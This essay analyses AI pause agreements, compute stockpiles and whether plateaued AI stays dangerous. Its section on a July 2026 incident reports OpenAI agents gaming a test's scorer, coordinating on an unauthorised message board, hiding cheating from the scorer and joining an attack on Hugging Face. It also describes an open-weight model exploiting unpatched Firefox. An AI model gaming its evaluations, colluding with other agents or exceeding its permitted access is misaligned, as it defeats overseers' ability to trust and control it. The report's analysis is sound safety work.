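The simplest version has two equal countries. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead if it starts when the pause begins. If it starts a year later, it has twice the initial research speed and needs about seven months. If it starts two years later, it needs less than four months.

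In the main example, with a follower six months behind, the time shrinks more slowly:

| Months into the pause | Months the leader has to respond | Detections per month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from the payoffs that Gan gives each country. If both keep the agreement, each gets 2.5. If one cheats and succeeds, it gets 3.2, and if both race, each gets 1.0. A country that gets caught in time falls back to 1.0, because its rival starts racing again. With a probability p of getting caught, cheating is worth:

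3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This is no better than 2.5 once p reaches about 32%. If inspections would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, the probability that they catch it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that probability to reach 32%, m × w has to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires a higher detection rate.

Inspections also cost money. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × m, and each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0). Neither will pay more than it gains, so m cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The agreement therefore works only while a country has at least this long to respond:

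0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

The time to respond falls below that at month 18.9. The countries could still deter cheating afterwards, but for them the burden of inspections would outweigh the benefits of cooperation.

Even before month 18.9, deterrence in this model offers only weak protection. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By the same formula, catching 90% of attempts would take about 0.19 detections a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay for. Two cautious governments might not sign such an agreement.

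### How much depends on Gan's inputs

Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values countries place on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks as well, the agreement might last only until month 12.4.

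Changing other inputs moves the date a long way:

| Change to the main example | Last month the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never works |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer, and so more valuable to both countries. They then have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for inspections.

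Gan's rate of growth in computing, a doubling every six months, is probably too high for a pause. It amounts to fourfold growth a year, much faster than chip additions have recently grown, and an agreement might slow them further. If no new chips arrived during the pause, a secret project would gain nothing by starting later, and the time to respond would not shrink. The shrinking response time Gan describes therefore depends on letting chip production continue. Negotiators could choose to stop production, but that would make the agreement much more expensive.

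Plan A's pause would last 60 months, well past all of these dates. The comparison is inexact, though, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, well below Plan A's level. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In the main example, a leader that did nothing until the scheduled restart after 36 months would still reach top-expert-dominating AI before the cheating follower. If only the lead at that point mattered, a follower would have much less to gain by cheating.

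The model also leaves out renewal. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades may keep an agreement they would break if they were deciding only once. On the other hand, Gan assumes inspectors never raise a false alarm, and in a real agreement one false alarm could restart the race.

The month 18.9 date therefore deserves little weight, but the reason behind it holds more generally. Two countries can keep their AI at the same level for years and still become less safe from each other, because each becomes able to break out faster, and an inspection system that is fast enough at the start may be too slow by the end.

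### What a pause stores up

A common objection to pauses also rests on the growing stock of chips. When the pause ends, developers have more computing power and perhaps better ideas, so AI improves in a sudden jump. Society then has less time to adapt to each level of AI than it would have had without a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed of progress as safeguards improve.

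The size of the jump depends mainly on how much computing capacity is added during the pause. If installed compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 98 times its original size after five years. If chip production stayed at today's level, it would be about 5.6 times its original size, and if deliveries stopped, it would not grow. At roughly 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in compute, the jump would be about 28 points in the first case, or two years of recent progress, and about ten in the second. Better algorithms would add to the jump unless the agreement also slowed research.

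Plan A allows a large stock of chips so that enormous numbers of expert-level AIs can work during the pause, and aims to slow algorithmic progress instead. In the discussion of the announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario's presentation proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips, which would in turn slow algorithmic progress. They think this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. The restriction would also limit the damage if somebody discovered a much more efficient algorithm, since there would be less hardware to run it on.

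Besides its cost, restricting chips could make a secret cluster more useful to whoever holds it. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would hardly matter in a world with Plan A's vast data centres, but it could be a big advantage in a world that had stopped making AI chips. Strict limits therefore need better inspections to find the chips that remain.

The other reply to the objection is that a jump is less dangerous if safety research has taught people how to handle it. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leading country lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the country moves its research computing into safety. If it gives all that computing to customers instead, the probability falls only to 71%. The stock of chips grows equally fast in both cases, so most of the benefit comes from the safety research rather than the delay.

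That result is not fully independent, because Gan chose how quickly safety research pays off so that an extra year's work would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which matches a judgement by the AI Futures Project. If alignment turned out to be much harder, a year of research might achieve very little, and the jump would matter more. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches top-expert-dominating AI. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the follower's AI instead remains dangerous until it also reaches that level, the chance is 79%.

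Countries may not need a pause to get some of this benefit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models an AI company that shifts resources from serving customers to extra safety research, without slowing its work on capabilities. This lowers the modelled risk from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also slows capabilities research. The model covers a single company with no rival and limits how much service customers can lose, so the result doesn't show that pauses are useless. It does suggest that a pause without a large safety programme would waste most of the opportunity to reduce risk.

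The jump also depends on how the pause ends. If both countries still trust the agreement, they can gradually release the stored computing and raise the limit on capabilities, as Plan A intends. If the agreement collapses, both will probably use all their computing as fast as they can. After five years of unrestricted chip production, they would start that race with almost a hundred times as much computing as they had when the pause began.

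## Whether AI that stopped short of superintelligence would still be dangerous

If AI progress levels off because of a technical limit, a shortage of inputs or an agreement that holds, the plateau will be safe only if the dangerous capabilities lie above the level where AI stops. People who hope for a plateau usually assume that they do. Nobody has measured the gap between useful and dangerous AI, so this assumption needs to be checked against what AI can already do.

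If no AI, alone or in a team, ever became superintelligent, none could take over the world in the way MIRI fears most. But people could still use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and a group of less capable agents could still escape its developer's control.

### Cyberattacks

Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI ran the tests on computers cut off from the internet. The model exploited the delay between a developer publishing a security fix and the fix reaching users. Attackers have long known about this delay, but exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

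GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. The same method failed on Chrome, though Epoch AI's researchers think it might work with better instructions or a stronger model. The method also relied on flaws that Firefox's developers had already found and fixed, so faster updates would have prevented the attacks.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GLM 5.3's cyber skills six to seven months behind those of the leading closed models, which only their developers can run. Those models therefore reached GLM 5.3's level in about the spring of 2026. A plateau that began today would come too late to prevent the risk of cyberattacks of this kind.

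### Biological misuse

The evidence on biology is much less clear. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models can give such help. A novice would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much these barriers still hold people back.

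Trained biologists do find AI useful. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before formal review) acknowledge using language models, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But the biologists mention tasks like reviewing literature, writing and coding. Those uses are poor evidence about whether an AI could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

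A plateau at today's level would leave this question open. Developers who could not rule out the danger in 2025 have even less reason to rule it out for stronger models, unless their safeguards have improved at least as much. The absence of biological attacks is also less reassuring than an absence of cyberattacks would be. Cyberattacks happen daily, so researchers can watch for an increase, but a biological attack would be rare, and the first serious one might be a catastrophe.

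### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei took place in July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

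One agent concluded that it could not solve its task honestly and set up an unauthorised message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted there, and they soon found a general way to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the board over the following days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents joined it. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring system worked so that they could trick it. Some agents ended their own attempts early to gather information for the others. They also tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

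None of this required superintelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 12 points below the current record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent" did most of the rest. The investigators looked mainly at one week of behaviour, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked or how far the break-in went. OpenAI has said its agents had been using such message boards in training since May, so the week in July was not an isolated lapse.

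In September 2026, Amodei forecast that within 6 to 12 months, agents with similar aims but greater skill might be able to take over the internet using a hard-to-remove botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He expects the potential damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards. The essay offers no calculation to support this judgement. The forecast also assumes that the agents' aims stay about as bad as they were in July, which better training might prevent.

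If he is right about the timing, a plateau would have to come very soon to help. At the recent rate of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 7 to 14 points in 6 to 12 months. Plan A's long pause, at the level of the top human experts, would start far beyond that point, so it depends on people making the agents trustworthy before then.

The investigators could reconstruct much of the incident because the agents wrote down their plans in their reasoning and on the message board. If AI stayed at this level, developers would have time to study such failures and correct them. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. At a plateau, capabilities would stop growing, so the controls would have a better chance of catching up.

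### Cheaper, more numerous and easier to get

Even if the best AI stopped improving, its effects could grow much larger as it became cheaper and more widely available. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips run agents better than their raw speed suggests, so each unit of computing capacity now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as it did a year earlier.

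Prices have fallen even faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of 8 October, reports that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter over the past three years. Over four quarters:

(1 − 0.47)^4 ≈ 0.08

The same work therefore costs about a thirteenth as much after a year. Suppose a kind of attack costs $1,000 per attempt and succeeds once in 100. Each success costs an average of $100,000 today, about $8,000 after a year and about $600 after two. Many more people can then afford to keep trying, even though the AI is no more skilful. This assumes that failed attempts do not alert the victim or the police, but they often do.

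Prices might not keep falling this fast at a plateau. They fall partly because developers learn to get the same performance from smaller models, and an agreement that banned AI research would slow that. A chip shortage could push some prices up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes how scarcity might make frontier models more expensive while most users moved to smaller ones, which would still improve quickly enough to match today's frontier before long. The price of a given level of ability would probably fall fastest if frontier models hit a technical ceiling while chip production and efficiency research continued.

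How many agents could the chips support? Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert the memory into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiply by the number of agents that each chip can run at once. The last row of this table adds a more modest case:

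| | Most capable models | A cheap model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 30 to 170 million | about 1.9 billion |
| Full-time workers with the same total hours | 140 to 700 million | about 8 billion |
| Agents if only a fifth of the chips run them | 6 to 34 million | about 380 million |

The figure of nearly two billion is an upper bound, because all the chips would have to be installed and running a cheap model around the clock, with none left for training or research. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job, so 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion such workers. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Li and Bye also stress that demand may not keep up with supply.

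Most of these agents would be doing harmless work for different customers, without a shared message board. Still, the attack on Hugging Face took only 700 agents. Having many copies helps most with work that divides easily, such as searching millions of programs for flaws, and much less when a job requires an idea that none of them can come up with.

Wider access may be a bigger danger than sheer numbers. Companies that run closed models can filter requests, cut off customers who misuse the models, and let defenders use a new model first. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes how Anthropic has reserved its Mythos models for selected defenders and providers of critical software. But people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

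While the best closed models keep improving, defenders who use them have a head start of about six months over anyone relying on open-weight models. If closed models stopped improving for technical reasons, open-weight models could catch up and end that head start. Governments could preserve it by agreeing to limit open-weight models to a lower level of capability than closed ones, although that would be unpopular with the many people who use open-weight models for ordinary work.

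### Little visible harm so far

The clearest public measure shows no effect from widely available AI's apparent skill at breaking into computers. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase over that period, which followed the launch of Claude Fable 5.

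This should count against the prediction that a wave of attacks would come as soon as the models could carry them out. But three months is a short time for criminals to change how they work, and Anthropic tries to stop customers from using its models for attacks. The polls are also a poor way to detect attacks on companies or governments, because ordinary people may never hear about them.

Figures on software flaws also look reassuring at first. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so AI has not made the average flaw more likely to be exploited.

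However, because the total has grown, a steady 1.4% share would mean that attackers have exploited at least 1,400 of the flaws recorded so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The harm may not have doubled, since attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against millions of people. Epoch AI also cautions that a spike in serious flaws recorded in July may partly reflect greater interest in looking for them. Many of the people looking are defenders, and a flaw they find and fix first is no longer a danger to anyone who installs the fix.

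Attackers were already relying more on software flaws before the newest models appeared. Clyde & Co cites Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 data breaches, in which 31% began with an exploited flaw and 13% with stolen passwords or other credentials. Verizon's studies usually cover the year to the previous October, so models released in 2026 can't have caused this shift. They could add to it, because AI is getting good at finding and exploiting flaws. For now, Clyde & Co expects AI mostly to increase the scale, speed and quality of familiar attacks.

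These figures suggest that harm follows capability with a delay. They give little indication of how long the delay will last, and they do not cover biological attacks or loss of control.

### Slow institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, but expect long delays between advances in its capabilities and their effects. They argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of those effects more than progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings and jobs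 around it.

On this view, whether AI levels off matters less than people think. A much better model would still have to get through hospitals' approval procedures, companies' habits and governments' rules. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They want to make resilience central and consider it the most neglected part. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which could mean installing security fixes faster, keeping backups that an attacker can't reach, or spotting a new disease early.

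Criminals face bottlenecks too, which may be one reason the polls are flat. A gang that can break into ten times as many computers still has to find buyers for the data and launder the money. But slow institutions can also make AI more dangerous. GLM 5.3 could break into Firefox in Epoch AI's test only because fixes take time to reach users. A hospital that needs months to approve an AI tool may be just as slow to install a security update, while attackers can use new tools without waiting for approval.

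The argument seems weakest for loss of control. The incident with OpenAI's agents took place at the company that built them, so it did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting them first. AI developers use new models in their own research almost immediately, so a new capability can have effects there with much less delay.

A plateau would make resilience easier to build, and resilience would make a plateau safer. If AI's ability to find flaws stopped improving, software developers could run the best model on their own code before attackers did, and over time fix most of what it could find. New code would bring new flaws, but developers could check it with the same model. Defences against disease take years to build, so they too would be easier to build if the danger stayed about the same. Without such work, falling prices and wider access would make the same AI more dangerous every year.

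### A plateau only in language models

Some researchers who expect a plateau expect it only in large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. They think these models may keep getting better at many things but will always be bad at some of the skills an AI would need to transform the world. Similarly, each new version of a chess program easily beats the last but is no closer to being able to run a company.

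People who hold this view can still expect superintelligence to come from another method, perhaps one that relies much more on learning by trial and error, as human brains do. Researchers might need 10 or 20 years to invent and refine such a method, or much less. A plateau in language models would then delay the danger without removing it, and some of what researchers had learned about keeping language models safe might not apply to the new systems.

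Such a plateau could also end suddenly. By some estimates, a human brain does less computation than a single good AI chip, so a better method might need far less hardware than today's models. Developers would already own enough chips to run it at a very large scale. But most progress in AI so far has come from many small improvements, and if the new method developed the same way, people would have some warning.

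If this view is right, a pause on training larger language models could bring the dangerous kind of AI closer, because more of the developers' researchers may start looking for new methods. A pause might instead delay it, because language models increasingly help researchers find new ideas, and that help would stop improving. Extending the pause to research would reduce the problem, but new ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres.

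Language models have also become harder to distinguish from other methods. Developers now train them with far more reinforcement learning than they did when researchers began making this argument, and reinforcement learning was one of the things language models were supposed to lack. If it supplies what was missing, the expected plateau may not come.

### When people stop paying attention

The main benefit of a plateau would be more time. Amodei wants it for public debate about how people should use AI, as well as for safety research. It is less certain that anyone would use the time well, because a plateau would also make AI seem less urgent.

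Anton Leicht wrote *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* in 2024, before most of the recent talk of plateaus. Leicht expects any plateau to be temporary and thinks politicians would relax while it lasted. Companies would press them to restart progress by removing safety rules. People who had warned of rapidly growing danger would look wrong, and politicians might ignore their later warnings.

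During a plateau, the means for faster progress would build up, as they would during a pause. Leicht asks readers to imagine that language models had arrived when computing was 100 times cheaper, and concludes that governments would have had much less time to respond. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, chips' performance per dollar would take more than 11 years to improve 100-fold. A large stock of chips could build up sooner, but only if companies kept buying them during the plateau. They probably wouldn't after a funding crash, so this risk is greater if the plateau has a technical or political cause.

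Leicht also worries that if a new kind of model arrived after a long plateau, its early faults would affect far more people than those of the first language models did. Those models made plenty of mistakes, but few people relied on them, so the mistakes did little harm. By the end of a long plateau, companies and public services would have built AI into their work and could adopt a new kind of model quickly through the same systems. The slow adoption that Kapoor and colleagues describe would protect society less the second time, because institutions would already have made many of the necessary changes.

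The plateau scares of 2024 and 2025 were too short to test any of this, but attention to dangers that people can't see often fades. Governments can prepare for that by training staff, securing access to AI companies and learning to measure what new models can do. Leicht prefers these steps to rules based on one forecast of progress.

He also advises people who warn about AI to allow for plateaus in their predictions. A plateau could discredit Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet, because its 12-month window ends in September 2027. If nothing has happened by then, the reason might be that AI had levelled off or that developers had fixed their agents in time, but many people would remember only that the warning had been wrong.
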